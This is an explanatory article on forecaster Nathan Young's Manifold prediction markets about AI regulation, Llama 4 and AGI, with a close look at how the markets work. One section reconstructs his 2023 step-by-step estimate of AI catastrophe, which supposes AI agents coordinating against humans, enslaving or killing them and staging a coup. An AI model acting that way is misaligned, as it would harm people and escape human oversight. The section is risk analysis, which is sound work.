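# Nathan Young's Manifold prediction markets on AI risk and AI timelines

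## Who Nathan Young is and how a Manifold market works

Nathan Young is a forecaster and question writer who has written markets about artificial intelligence (AI) on Manifold, a prediction market website where people bet play money on future events. Users trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share that would pay 1 sells for 0.30, one can read the price as a 30% probability. In 2023, Young linked markets to the steps of an argument about AI catastrophe. He has also built a dashboard that shows a Manifold market beside other forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most mental work, will arrive.

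### Young's forecasting work

When Manifold started, Young was already writing and moderating questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people are scored on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of betting against each other. In December 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave him $5,000 from a grants round that drew 656 applications. The grant was for writing more Metaculus questions and connecting forecasters with effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, according to *ACX Grants Results*. Alexander thought Young knew people who could bring formal forecasting into their organisations.

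The grant seems to have produced little. Alexander wrote in a later progress report that Young had since won much larger grants, particularly for a platform for generating forecasting questions, and had given the original project lower priority with Alexander's approval. The report is preserved in *Nathan Young*, an archive page of the blog's mentions of him. On Manifund, a charitable funding site that grew out of Manifold, Young describes himself as a forecaster at the Swift Centre and a builder of two tools, Estimaker and Viewpoints.xyz. In *Will bird flu be the next Covid?*, he announced a bird flu dashboard that he made with a collaborator named Rob. The dashboard draws on forecasting sites, prediction markets and US public health data, according to Product Hunt's *Bird Flu Risk Dashboard*.

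Young tends to respond to claims by looking for something to bet on. Under a funding proposal on Manifund, he linked a market he had made about the applicant and asked what deadline would suit a question on whether the lab would manufacture twenty or more antiviral candidates. In November 2022, just after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had funded many effective altruist projects, he created "scandal markets" on whether various trusted people were committing fraud. FTX's associates said they could not have known, while others said the warning signs were obvious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander explained how such a market could settle the next argument of this kind: if the price was 1% before a scandal broke, the surprised associates were right, and if it was 66%, their critics were.

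Alexander at first promised to cut ties with anyone whose price stayed above 33%, or else to explain in public why he had not. He later said this promise was partly a mistake and partly a joke. Young soon deleted the markets. Alexander first said this was because some people had taken them too seriously, but about a week later he wrote that "some important people" had asked Young to take them down. Other users created replacements.

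Alexander also saw a difficulty in settling such bets. Few sexual assault cases reach a court, so a market that required a conviction would show a low price even for a known offender. If one person decides the outcome instead, the result depends heavily on who that person is, and a high price might influence their decision.

### Who asks and who decides

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. Manifold let anyone write a question and decide its answer, whereas a core team chose the questions on other prediction markets of the time.

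The creator of a market writes a question and its resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as the event happening. The creator also sets a closing date, when trading stops, and pays a fee, which goes into a pool that others can trade against. Resolution, when the market ends and the winners are paid, is a separate step and may come years after the closing date. Each winning share pays one mana (Ṁ1), Manifold's play money. A creator can also resolve a market to a percentage. At 30%, a hundred YES shares pay Ṁ30 and a hundred NO shares pay Ṁ70.

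In Manifold Markets' *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, the founders conceded that a creator might be dishonest, or that traders might disagree with a resolution and have no recourse. In September 2022, Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) still gave a one-word answer, "Nothing," to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market wrongly or never resolves it. It also allowed creators to bet in their own markets.

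By April 2026 Manifold had tightened this slightly, telling users that moderators would overturn resolutions in exceptional cases, though creators could still use their own judgement. Manifold also expects creators to clarify criteria that turn out to be vague or that events have made outdated. This gives creators a lot of power over a question like "has AGI arrived?", because a clarification can change what people are betting on after they have bought shares.

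### What mana has been worth

For its first two years, mana had a fixed exchange rate with the dollar. Users could buy Ṁ100 for $1, and Manifold would donate $1 to a charity for every Ṁ100 they gave up. Manifold Markets presented the charity scheme as a reply to the common complaint that nobody has a reason to care about fake currency. Manifold capped these donations at $10,000 a month from January 2024 (Manifold, 2023).

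In spring 2024 Manifold announced a tenfold cut in the value of mana, so that from 1 May a dollar would take Ṁ1,000. The company wanted to offer cash prizes, which would turn the mana in people's accounts into something like a debt. In *Why pivot*, it explained that users had bought about $130,000 of mana, while donations were on course to pass $500,000, most of it from a grant. Young was among those who objected, commenting under Henri Thunberg's *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024). He wrote that he had $320 on the site, that the short notice felt like being "defected against", and that he did not see why the cut had to be tenfold when 30% might do. Chen, who had recently left the company, agreed with much of this and called the change "a terrible solution".

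The cash prizes, paid through a second currency called sweepcash, ran from September 2024 to 28 March 2025. Manifold then told its investors that usage was lower than expected and that the site was returning to play money. By June 2025 the charity programme had stopped. One user recalled in *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* (2025) that the price of mana had gone back to Ṁ100 per dollar. Users can still buy mana but can't turn it into cash.

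Mana figures from different years are therefore hard to compare. In October 2025, a user called Eliza estimated in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) that Ṁ100 in 2023 was worth about as much as Ṁ1,000 at the time of writing. This history also matters to the founders' argument for play money. They argued that people who bet well build up a balance and gain influence over prices, while people who bet badly lose it, but this is true only to the extent that balances reflect skill. In the June 2025 discussion, another user admitted having "no prediction skills" and a net worth of Ṁ50,000, thanks to being in the right place at the right time.

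### One trade, worked through

A trader on Manifold need not wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. An automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares, will always quote a price. In its simplest form it follows two rules. If the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, then

*y* × *n* stays constant through every trade, and

price of YES = *n* / (*y* + *n*).

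A new market might hold 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares. Their product is 10,000 and the price is 100/200, or 50%. A trader then bets Ṁ50 on YES.

1. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares. It can do this safely, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains, because one YES and one NO together always pay exactly Ṁ1. The pool now holds 150 of each.
2. It hands YES shares to the trader until the product is back at 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 10,000/150, or 66.7, YES shares.
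3. The trader receives 150 − 66.7 = 83.3 YES shares, at an average price of Ṁ0.60.
4. The new price is 150/(66.7 + 150), or 69%.

If the event happens, the trader collects Ṁ83, a profit of Ṁ33; if not, the trader loses the Ṁ50. These figures leave out fees, which would have been about Ṁ1.50 under the 2022 schedule. A test in the *prediction_market* software library on docs.rs does the same calculation at double the scale, with a bet of 100 against pools of 200 buying 166 shares after rounding down.

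Manifold's actual formula for yes/no markets adds a weight, *p*, and keeps *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) constant. Under the simple rule, a creator with Ṁ100 who wanted to open a market at 33% could put in 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, leaving the other 50 NO shares unused. The weight lets the full Ṁ100 go into the pool. At *p* = 0.5, the formula gives the same prices as the simple rule.

Now suppose a second trader is sure that 50% was right. Betting Ṁ33 on NO buys 83 NO shares and brings the price back to 50%. If this trader is correct, the expected profit is about Ṁ8, or eight cents at the old rate. Hardly anyone will research a hard question for that amount. Manifold relies on people doing it for fun or for standing on the site, but if nobody does, the price will stay at 69%. In a thin market, one with a small pool and few traders, the price may be one person's opinion.

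Alexander tried this in November 2022 on a scandal market about Chen, with Chen's permission. He spent Ṁ200, about $2, and pushed the price from 4% to 95%. Within forty minutes, other traders had returned it to 4%. He took that as a fairly good sign, but noted that a real manipulator might move the price by a few points at a time. A market about Manifold's own co-founder also probably had more people watching it than most.

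### Reading a market page

Three figures on a market page help show whether many people have bet or only a few. The number of traders is the number of accounts that have bet. Liquidity is the mana in the pool, and it determines how far one bet moves the price. The Ṁ50 bet above would have moved the price only to 52% if the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind instead of 100. Volume is the total mana traded, and two people betting repeatedly against each other can make it large.

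Manifold markets can be small. In May 2026, a question about Manifold's next change of business model had 12 traders, and neither of the two mana totals on its page was above Ṁ333. Even if the larger total was the trading volume, the average was less than Ṁ30 per trader.

Manifold for a time added Ṁ20 of its own mana for each of a market's first fifty traders, so an older market may have a deep liquidity pool that no user chose to fund. On multiple-choice markets, the listed liquidity total can mislead. In Eliza's worked example, users had put Ṁ2,000 into a market with three answers, but the pool was worth only Ṁ1,084, partly because traders had used some of it up and partly because the software discards shares when someone adds liquidity at uneven prices.

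None of the three figures shows standing orders, such as a trader's offer to buy NO whenever the price reaches 30%. Manifold fills these offers before it trades against the pool. A price that stays at 30% for months may therefore reflect wide agreement or a large order from one wealthy account.

The figures also don't show who is trading, which could matter on AI questions. Manifold told its investors in 2025 that a significant share of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and certain finance firms. In its 2022 FAQ, Manifold encouraged people to trade on private information, saying this makes prices more accurate. So a thinly traded AI market might contain one very well-informed bet, but an outsider couldn't easily tell.

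### Cancelled markets and questions nobody can settle

Manifold can also resolve a market to N/A, which cancels it. Traders get their mana back, anyone who had sold shares at a profit loses that profit, and whoever supplied the liquidity gets a refund. The main drawback is that people's mana has been tied up for no return, perhaps for years, though interest-free loans against open positions reduce this problem.

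A conditional market works by cancelling all bets unless some other event happens first. An example is the question "If Congress passes a certain AI law, will a certain company move abroad?" If the law fails, the market resolves N/A and every bet is undone. Traders can therefore ignore the possibility that the law fails, and the price at which a bet breaks even is the probability that the company moves given that the law passes.

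An older Manifold FAQ listed conditional markets as a valid use of N/A, and creators could cancel their own markets. By April 2026 only moderators and staff could cancel a market, and Manifold was warning users not to create markets expecting them to resolve N/A. A conditional market now depends on a moderator being willing to cancel it.

Manifold's rules for creators give "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a market that can never be resolved. Moderators can drop such markets from the site's rankings and cut off their bonuses. Someone who bought YES and was right would not be alive to collect, so only NO could ever pay out, whatever the trader believes about the risk.

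## The AI questions Young wrote: wording, resolution and trading

Two of Young's AI markets were conditional on the same California bill, SB 1047, and somebody had to cancel them if it failed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to set up safety programmes before training them, to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

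### Who would the bill have covered?

Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about which developers it would cover. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he was aiming only at the very largest models, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* raised the concern that it would reach further. Open-weight models are useful to startups and academic researchers because anyone can download, run and modify them.

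Young's Manifold question *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* could have helped settle this. It would resolve YES if the bill covered an open-source model from anyone other than Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

Young defined "cover" by pasting the bill's definitions into the market. The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts. The bill adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation.

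A newly trained model had to pass both tests, and the dollar test would probably have come to matter more. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halves, the same training run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it. Another user made this point in Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models*, a market on whether developers would stop just short of the cutoff. So the main way for Young's market to resolve YES was for a developer outside the six to spend over $100 million training a model and then give it away.

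The other user's question also reveals a weakness in Young's. If the bill had passed and every small developer had kept spending to $99 million to avoid it, Young's market would have resolved NO. That would have seemed to support Wiener's side, even though the bill would have been holding open-source developers back.

### Rules for counting organisations

Young wrote a companion market, *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10*, on whether the bill would cover models from more than ten organisations in 2029. It has the same legal text and fine print. A model belongs to the organisation that owns or fine-tuned it. OpenAI counts once, although it consists of several legal bodies, and national branches of one company do not count separately. OpenAI's models do not count towards Microsoft, which would need its own model or a large enough fine-tuned one, unless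 California took a different view.

Young left open how to count Google DeepMind and another part of its parent company, Alphabet, if both had covered models. He was "minded to say that's 2" but wanted to hear from traders. The ruling could have decided a close count in the sister market. A single model is enough for YES in the open-source market, so the number of organisations hardly matters there, but the same ruling would have decided whether Young's exclusion of Google DeepMind also covered another Alphabet company.

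Copying a definition from a statute saves a question writer from inventing one, but it can bring in cases the writer didn't have in mind. Young also counted "covered model derivatives", which in the bill included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software. If Meta had released a covered model and a startup had built it into a product, the startup would have had a derivative. One could argue either way about whether it had "created" a model, as Young's rules required. Young also never defined "open source" in this market, and companies and programmers disagree about what it means.

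### Trading on the two markets, and what happened after the veto

Six people traded a total of Ṁ1,165, by then worth a little over a dollar, on the open-source market. The market probability was 45%. One commenter thought Mistral, a French AI company, was the most likely to be covered.

The sister market did somewhat better. On 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto, it stood at 55%, with 13 traders and a volume of Ṁ5,125. One trader, who had bought Ṁ200 of YES, called the price "crazy low" and put the fair value at about 80%, because more than ten organisations already had models as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This seems to be weaker evidence than the trader thought, since the bill defined the models it covered by computing and cost, not ability. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's targets as models so advanced "that they are not yet known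 to exist".

The two prices are only loosely consistent. If the bill covered more than ten organisations, at least five of them would be outside Young's six. Suppose that in that case there was an 80% chance that one of those five had an open-source model. Multiplying 55% by 80% gives 44%, which leaves only 1 percentage point of the 45% for the bill covering an open-source model but ten or fewer organisations. The open-source question's earlier deadline explains part of this, and with so little at stake nobody had much reason to correct the rest.

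Young's rules said that both markets would resolve N/A if Newsom vetoed the bill. The sister market resolved N/A on 22 October, probably in 2024. Its trader count and volume had not changed since 20 September, so apparently nobody traded it during the last days of the fight over the bill.

The open-source market stayed open. Copies of its Manifold page stored on 3 January and 13 October 2025 both still showed a 45% chance, with the same six traders and the same volume. By October somebody had commented, "This should resolve NA." Once everybody expects a refund, nobody gains by correcting the price, so it can stay wherever the last trader left it. A reader could easily have mistaken the 45% for a live forecast.

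### The simpler question about the same bill

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had a plainer market on Manifold, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* It resolved NO on 29 September, the day of the veto. The cash-prize version had 103 traders.

Mowshowitz's rules were a few lines long. The market would resolve YES only if SB 1047 became law in substantively similar form. He would not count a bill so weakened that it did essentially nothing, or a different bill on the same subject. He kept some discretion, as Young did, but never had to use it, because Newsom's veto left nothing to interpret.

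People also wanted this kind of question answered at the time. In a discussion called *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant started from a 15% base rate for vetoes and said that a Manifold question was the only evidence they had seen for a higher figure. A market on what the bill might cover in 2028 would have been little help to someone in that position.

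Still, Young had picked the more interesting subject. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. Mowshowitz didn't believe this was the real reason, since Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect. Traders commenting on Mowshowitz's market argued about the same passage, and two of them eventually agreed that Newsom was asking for broader rules on the size of models and narrower rules on their uses. A well-traded forecast of how many developers the bill would reach would have helped in that argument, but Young's two markets had too little trading to provide one.

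### Llama 4 and the four-way market

The most heavily traded AI market that can be traced to Young is Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, which he combined with a second question: would Meta release Llama 4, the next in its series of language models, as open source? Traders could buy any of four outcomes:

- the bill becomes law and Llama 4 is open source;
- the bill becomes law and Llama 4 is not open source;
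- the bill fails and Llama 4 is open source;
- the bill fails and Llama 4 is not open source.

This design avoids the problem of cancellation. One of the four outcomes has to happen, so the market can pay out whether or not the bill passes, and the conditional forecasts can still be calculated from the prices. An early copy of the Manifold market, of uncertain date, shows 16 traders, a volume of Ṁ7,591, and prices of 4%, 4%, 71% and 21% for the four outcomes. These prices imply that Llama 4 had a 50% chance of being open if the bill became law, or 4/(4 + 4), and a 77% chance if it failed, or 71/(71 + 21), a difference of 27 percentage points.

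That result is unreliable. The prices gave the bill only an 8% chance of becoming law, whereas people were discussing a roughly even chance of a veto before Newsom decided. The copy may well date from just after the veto, in which case the two 4% prices remained only because nobody had bothered to sell them down. Even if the copy is older, the bill need not have caused a gap between the two conditional chances, since something else, such as a serious AI accident, could have made both the bill and a closed Llama 4 more likely.

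After the veto, the result depended only on the Llama half of the question. By 28 April 2025, a few weeks after Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, the third outcome was trading at 96% on Manifold. But Young didn't resolve the market. His rules required Meta to release a model named Llama 4, or one a reasonable observer would regard as the successor to Llama 3, and Meta had announced but not released a much larger model, Behemoth.

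A trader called Bayesian had warned beforehand that Meta might open a smaller Llama 4 and keep a bigger one closed. Young replied that he would have to look into it, and asked whether the medium-sized model seemed like a successor to Llama 3. Bayesian leaned towards no but said it was close. Maverick had 402 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about the same as the largest Llama 3, which had 405 billion, and it performed better. Behemoth, at about 2 trillion, was the flagship, as the 405-billion model had been before it. Bayesian also thought that the largest Llama 3 and Behemoth had each taken around 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If so, even Meta's flagships used only about half of SB 1047's computing threshold.

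Another trader, who admitted having bought the price up to 95%, thought it would be strange for Meta to open both of the models it had released and for the market still to resolve to "not open source" because of a third, unreleased model. The strict wording supports this trader on the name, since Meta did call the released models Llama 4, but less so on the licence. Young required "an open-source license" and gave MIT, Apache and GPL as examples. Meta released Llama 4 under its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Programmers don't usually count such a licence as open source, so on a literal reading the 96% outcome should lose. The traders seem to have assumed that Young meant downloadable weights.

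He had also written that the half about the bill would resolve YES if the governor signed it, although a bill can become law in California without a signature. The governor vetoed the bill, so this gap in the wording didn't affect the resolution.

In a copy stored on 3 November 2025, the market was still open, with 17 traders and about Ṁ12,000 of volume. The leading outcome had fallen to 93%, and "the bill fails and Llama 4 is not open source" had risen from 3% to 6%. Since Scout and Maverick had been out for about seven months, much of that 6% presumably reflected the chance that Young would rule that they were not open source.

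### A hedge fund as a stand-in for AGI

None of the AI markets that can be traced to Young is directly about when AGI will arrive or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and none seems to have drawn much attention outside Manifold. The clearest case of someone building on his work is a political market by Ammon Lam on whether Young's market on Joe Biden's 2024 nomination would be mostly above 90% on 22 May 2023. Lam's market had five traders and resolved NO. It appears in a dataset of Manifold questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

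The closest Young came to writing a market on AGI was one on whether an AI would run a $1 billion market-neutral hedge fund that outperforms. A market-neutral fund balances bets that some shares will rise against bets that others will fall, so it can't make money just because the whole market goes up. The market's full criteria, price and trading history have not turned up, so the only source is Young's own description. He had in mind an AI running all of a fund's functions in 2030, and his own estimate of the chance in 2023 was 20%.

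He argued that such a fund would need much of what people mean by AGI, because it has to make decisions, find valuable insights and deal with human institutions on a large scale. The test is attractive because other investors compete for the same money, so an AI can't succeed by memorising answers, and because a fund's returns are easier to check than an AI's intelligence.

But picking shares well may not require general intelligence. Researchers at Stanford's business school trained an AI analyst, which nobody would call an AGI, to predict share prices from 170 variables, using market data from 1980 to 1990. They then let it adjust the portfolios of human fund managers from 1990 to 2020. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter, and the AI's changes added another $17.1 million. The AI beat 93% of the managers. This was a test on past data, where the AI's trades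 couldn't move prices and rivals couldn't copy them, so live results would probably be worse.

Much therefore depends on what "run" means. Funds that describe themselves as AI-driven held roughly 1.2% to 1.4% of US hedge fund assets between 2022 and 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). If people still raise the money, choose the strategy and deal with regulators, the AI is doing only part of the job that Young described. The period matters too, because if a hundred AI-run funds each had an even chance of beating their benchmark in any year, about twelve would do it three years in a row by luck.

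The test could also miss an AGI that had arrived. Investors or regulators might insist on a human in charge long after the AI could do the work alone. And if every fund had an equally capable AI, none could easily outperform the rest.

Hedge fund managers may be heading for something in between. In Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026), Divya Nettimi, whose fund manages $2 billion, said she expected funds to have fleets of AI agents helping with research and trading within three to five years. She imagined an analyst covering 200 stocks instead of 20. On her timetable this would happen between 2029 and 2031, but it would not meet Young's condition because the analyst would still be there.

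## How Young linked markets to an estimate of AI catastrophe

Young brought up the hedge fund in a longer argument about where AI is heading. In *AI risk/reward*, Young (2023) divided the question of whether AI will end in catastrophe into steps, gave each step a probability and linked some of the steps to Manifold markets. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 4 May 2023. He had built the model in about two days and asked readers to tell him which numbers were wrong.

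### The steps

Young began with a 65% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to do any task on a computer as well as the best humans and at least as fast. An AI-run hedge fund in 2030 would be an early sign of this. He partly anticipated the objection that running a fund might take only a narrow skill. He thought that if the AI didn't delegate to subordinate AIs, it might just be very good at one kind of prediction.

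He then asked how many top AI agents there would be. An agent is an AI that acts on its own to reach goals, and many agents can run on copies of one model. Young gave a 19% chance to one to five top agents and 81% to six or more, though the summary at the top of his post has 18% and 82%. He defined a top agent as one ten times better than all other agents and humans. Only one agent could meet that definition, so he presumably meant a group that far ahead of everyone else. He leaned towards many agents because an AI that improves itself quickly has to keep the same goals as it changes, and he expected this to be hard for much the same reasons that making AI safe is hard for people.

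The number of agents mattered because Young expected a few dominant ones to be more alien and ruthless. He put the chance that agents would avoid plans involving slavery or genocide at 45% if there were few and 85% if there were many. The summary gives only the 85% figure. His evidence was that language models had fairly human preferences unless someone deliberately prompted them otherwise, and that no company wants a product that occasionally favours genocide. Those language models were much weaker than the AIs he was forecasting, and he admitted he was "not remotely confident enough".

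An AI without this aversion would still need a motive. Young thought there was a 60% chance that AIs' plans would go better with humans out of the way (50% for enslaved and 10% for dead). "I can't really think of good arguments here," he wrote, though halving this figure would halve the estimated risk of catastrophe.

If there were many agents, they would also have to coordinate against humans, and he put the chance of that at 42%. The closest item in his summary is a 40% chance that AIs trade much better with each other than with humans. Finally, the AIs would need enough resources, and their coup would have to succeed. The summary and the main text differ more on resources. In the summary, the median share of world GDP under an AGI's control in 2040 is 30% with few agents and 26% with many, but in the text Young guessed that a few dominant agents would control most resources.

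At the end of all this he gave a 3% chance that AI will kill or enslave us by 2050.

### Multiplying them together

Young did the arithmetic in an interactive model, but readers can reconstruct most of it from the probabilities in his text. The table assumes that superhuman AI already exists.

| Step | Few dominant agents | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of world | 19% | 81% |
| Agents do not avoid slavery or genocide | 55% | 15% |
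| Their goals go better with humans dead or enslaved | 60% | 60% |
| They coordinate against humans | not needed | 42% |
| Product | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Adding the two products and multiplying by the 65% chance of superhuman AI gives

0.65 × (0.19 × 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.42) ≈ 6%.

This reconstruction assumes that the 60% applies equally to both kinds of world. It also leaves out superhuman AI that arrives between 2040 and 2050, which would add a little.

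The two remaining steps, resources and a successful coup, would have to halve the risk to bring it from 6% to 3%, which they would do if each had a 70% chance. But Young had also moved his figure "a bit" towards the median of the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, because doing so usually improves his forecasts. If their median was below his own figure, this adjustment accounted for some of the halving, and he must have thought the two steps were more likely than that.

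He was more open about the size of such an adjustment in another part of the model, which estimated the chance that we will end ageing by 2050. His own calculation gave 43%, and he guessed that superforecasters would say no more than 1%. He settled on 13%, lower than the plain average of 22%, and called the correction his "bodge factor".

A correction like this can affect an estimate more than the argument it corrects. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a later estimate that also works through a list of claims, gives 42.22% from the arguments alone and 17.42% after considering everything else. The final figure was higher than in the previous version, mostly because the downward correction was smaller and only modestly because of new evidence.

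In the reconstruction, the chance of reaching the last two steps is 33% with superhuman AI and a few dominant agents, but just under 4% with many agents. So about two thirds of the 6% risk in Young's model comes from the scenario with a few dominant agents, to which Young gave only a 19% chance.

Young thought many agents would be safer because a terrible plan would need a chain of AIs to carry it out, and a single good one could report it. He argued that one good AI might be enough to prevent a disaster, though people usually worry about a single bad one causing it. He suggested training AIs to report suspected wrongdoing, and requiring a human to be involved in any transaction above a certain size.

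This works well if the agents differ. If ten agents each had an independent 85% chance of refusing, a plan that needed all ten would almost never go ahead. But ten copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply. Young counted agents rather than models, so his 81% includes worlds where thousands of agents share the same flaw. He also thought AIs would find each other easier to understand than humans and so make better allies, which would make an informer less likely.

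### Five markets and no prices

Young linked five markets in the post:

- whether AI will do any computer task as well as the best humans by 2040;
- whether AIs would be better than humans at science in 2025;
- whether AI will run a hedge fund in 2030;
- whether one language model will be ten times more competent than all others in 2027;
- whether he will live to be 1,000.

The hedge fund market was his own. He named no creators for the other four and quoted no price for any of the five.

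Javier Prieto, a reader, asked whether the tool pulled data from Manifold. Young replied that he had placed the markets by hand. The calculation ran in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, and the markets' addresses were in code comments, which the computer ignores. Changes in the markets therefore did not update his 3% estimate. The links let him and his readers consult the markets, which could influence the result only through his judgement.

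The science market could not have had much effect even on the diagram, because Young hadn't worked out how to connect its box to the rest, as he acknowledged in a footnote. He thought that an AI able to make new discoveries could probably do a lot else.

Young could have used a market price in the calculation. He gave the hedge fund a 20% chance. Suppose he had also thought that seeing such a fund in 2030 would raise his estimate for superhuman AI from 65% to 95%. To be consistent, he would have to lower it to 57.5% if no such fund appeared, because 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 57.5% = 65%. The reconstructed 6% would become 8.9% with the fund and 5.4% without it, which isn't a large difference for a market that takes seven years to settle.

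The 2027 market matters more because it bears on whether there will be few dominant agents or many. If a runaway leader in 2027 persuaded Young to raise the chance of a few dominant agents from 19% to 50%, the reconstructed risk would double to 12%. The outcome is still open, but most of the evidence since 2023 has been against a single leader. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025) lists more than half a dozen companies, and the American and Chinese governments, that might share the proceeds of AI. Revenue is an imperfect measure of competence, but rivals would struggle to sell models a tenth as good as the leader's.

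The science question was about 2025, which has passed. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs to which AI had contributed, though much of this came after mid-2025. An AI can make important discoveries without being better than humans at science overall, so the answer depends on which the market's rules required.

The five markets are all about future AI capabilities or technological developments. They don't cover whether AIs will be averse to genocide, gain from enslaving us, or act together, even though Young had the least evidence about these steps. He asked readers what other markets he could add.

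### "A made up number"

Near the end of the post, Young argued against discussing P(doom), a person's single probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though he called himself one of the worst offenders. He wrote that people who compare these figures "end up arguing over a made up number" when they could be comparing predictions about the next three years or so. He thought forecasts beyond three years were terrible.

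Young's own model ran to 2050, and of the five markets, only the one on science in 2025 fell clearly within three years. He offered a partial defense of forecasting that far ahead, saying that long-term forecasts are usually wrong but the process of making them is useful. The steps in his model do give people something more specific to disagree about. Two people who both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% might find that one thinks superhuman AI is unlikely while the other expects it to be benign.

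Still, deciding whether to support a pause in AI development requires at least a rough idea of the long-term danger, which three-year forecasts alone can't provide. Young evidently didn't think a low probability of catastrophe ruled out supporting a pause. In 2023 he gave $100 on Manifund to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, saying he wanted some pushback available if the AI companies stopped cooperating.

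Young had asked for corrections to *AI risk/reward* but got few. The post received 37 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and comments from three people other than Young, none of whom disputed any of its numbers. One called the idea of AI whistleblowers "genius", and Young replied that the idea wasn't his. The copy on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, got 3 points and no comments.

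Young told Prieto that he might also interview researchers and build their models. He did this with Katja Grace, who studies arguments about AI risk. She gave 50% for AI tools that could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff by 2040, 70% for AI agents then controlling most resources, 90% for those agents achieving their goals and 50% for the goals being bad. These multiply to about 16%, or 15% after a small allowance for policy that slows AI down. Grace had first said 25% for bad goals, but doubled it because the final result seemed too low. This may have been sensible, since a person can have better grounds for a conclusion than for one of the steps, but it means the steps were no longer an independent check on her overall view.

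Young kept giving figures for P(doom) after calling it unhelpful. The notes for the podcast episode *#8 Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (April 2024) put his P(doom) at 2–9% and described him as a "tentative AI optimist". In September 2025 Young wrote that his P(doom) had fallen from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years, "vibewise". He spent about half an hour writing the piece, and he still considered AI a very serious issue.

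Young lowered his estimate from 5% to 1% partly because AGI seemed further off, which would leave more time for regulation, and because the public was coming to dislike AI. His reasons for a higher estimate included tension between the US and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt at getting AI right. One reader of *My AI vibes are shifting* on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't see why these considerations justified such a large drop. Another objected that although AGI seemed further off than it had in early 2025, it didn't seem further off than in 2023, the year Young was using for comparison.

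The three figures aren't directly comparable either, because the 3% in the 2023 model was the chance of being killed or enslaved by 2050, whereas Young attached no date or definition to the 5% and the 1%.

### Why a market on extinction gets the price wrong

Traders who correctly bet YES in a market on the last step of Young's model could not collect, which is the same flaw as in Manifold's example of a market that can never be resolved. Suppose a market on human extinction trades at 13%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 50%. In an ordinary market, the trader should buy YES, because a share worth Ṁ0.50 costs only Ṁ0.13. In the extinction market, a trader who cares only about mana should never buy YES to hold, whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90%. If humans were enslaved instead, the winners would be alive but would probably have trouble collecting.

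The long wait for a payout keeps NO buyers from pushing the price down to zero. Around the start of 2025, Manifold's markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% to 13%. Taken literally, this means that ninety years of very advanced AI would add almost nothing to the danger. A simpler explanation is that nobody wanted to correct the prices. A NO share on the 2100 market cost about Ṁ0.88 and would pay Ṁ1 after 75 years, a return of less than 0.2% a year.

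The payout problem can make a price too low, while the wait can leave it too high. Adding a few points to the price of every extinction market cannot correct this, because the errors differ in size and even in direction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely, tried to get around the problem with a market on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 that would resolve N/A in 2027. Traders can buy YES, sell if the price rises, and use the profit until the N/A resolution reverses it. But this means they are betting on what other traders will pay later, and the market never settles who was right about extinction. Around the start of 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while Martin Randall's more conventional market on the same question stood at 5%. Yudkowsky's design might explain the gap, or people who agree with him might be more likely to find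 and trade on his market.

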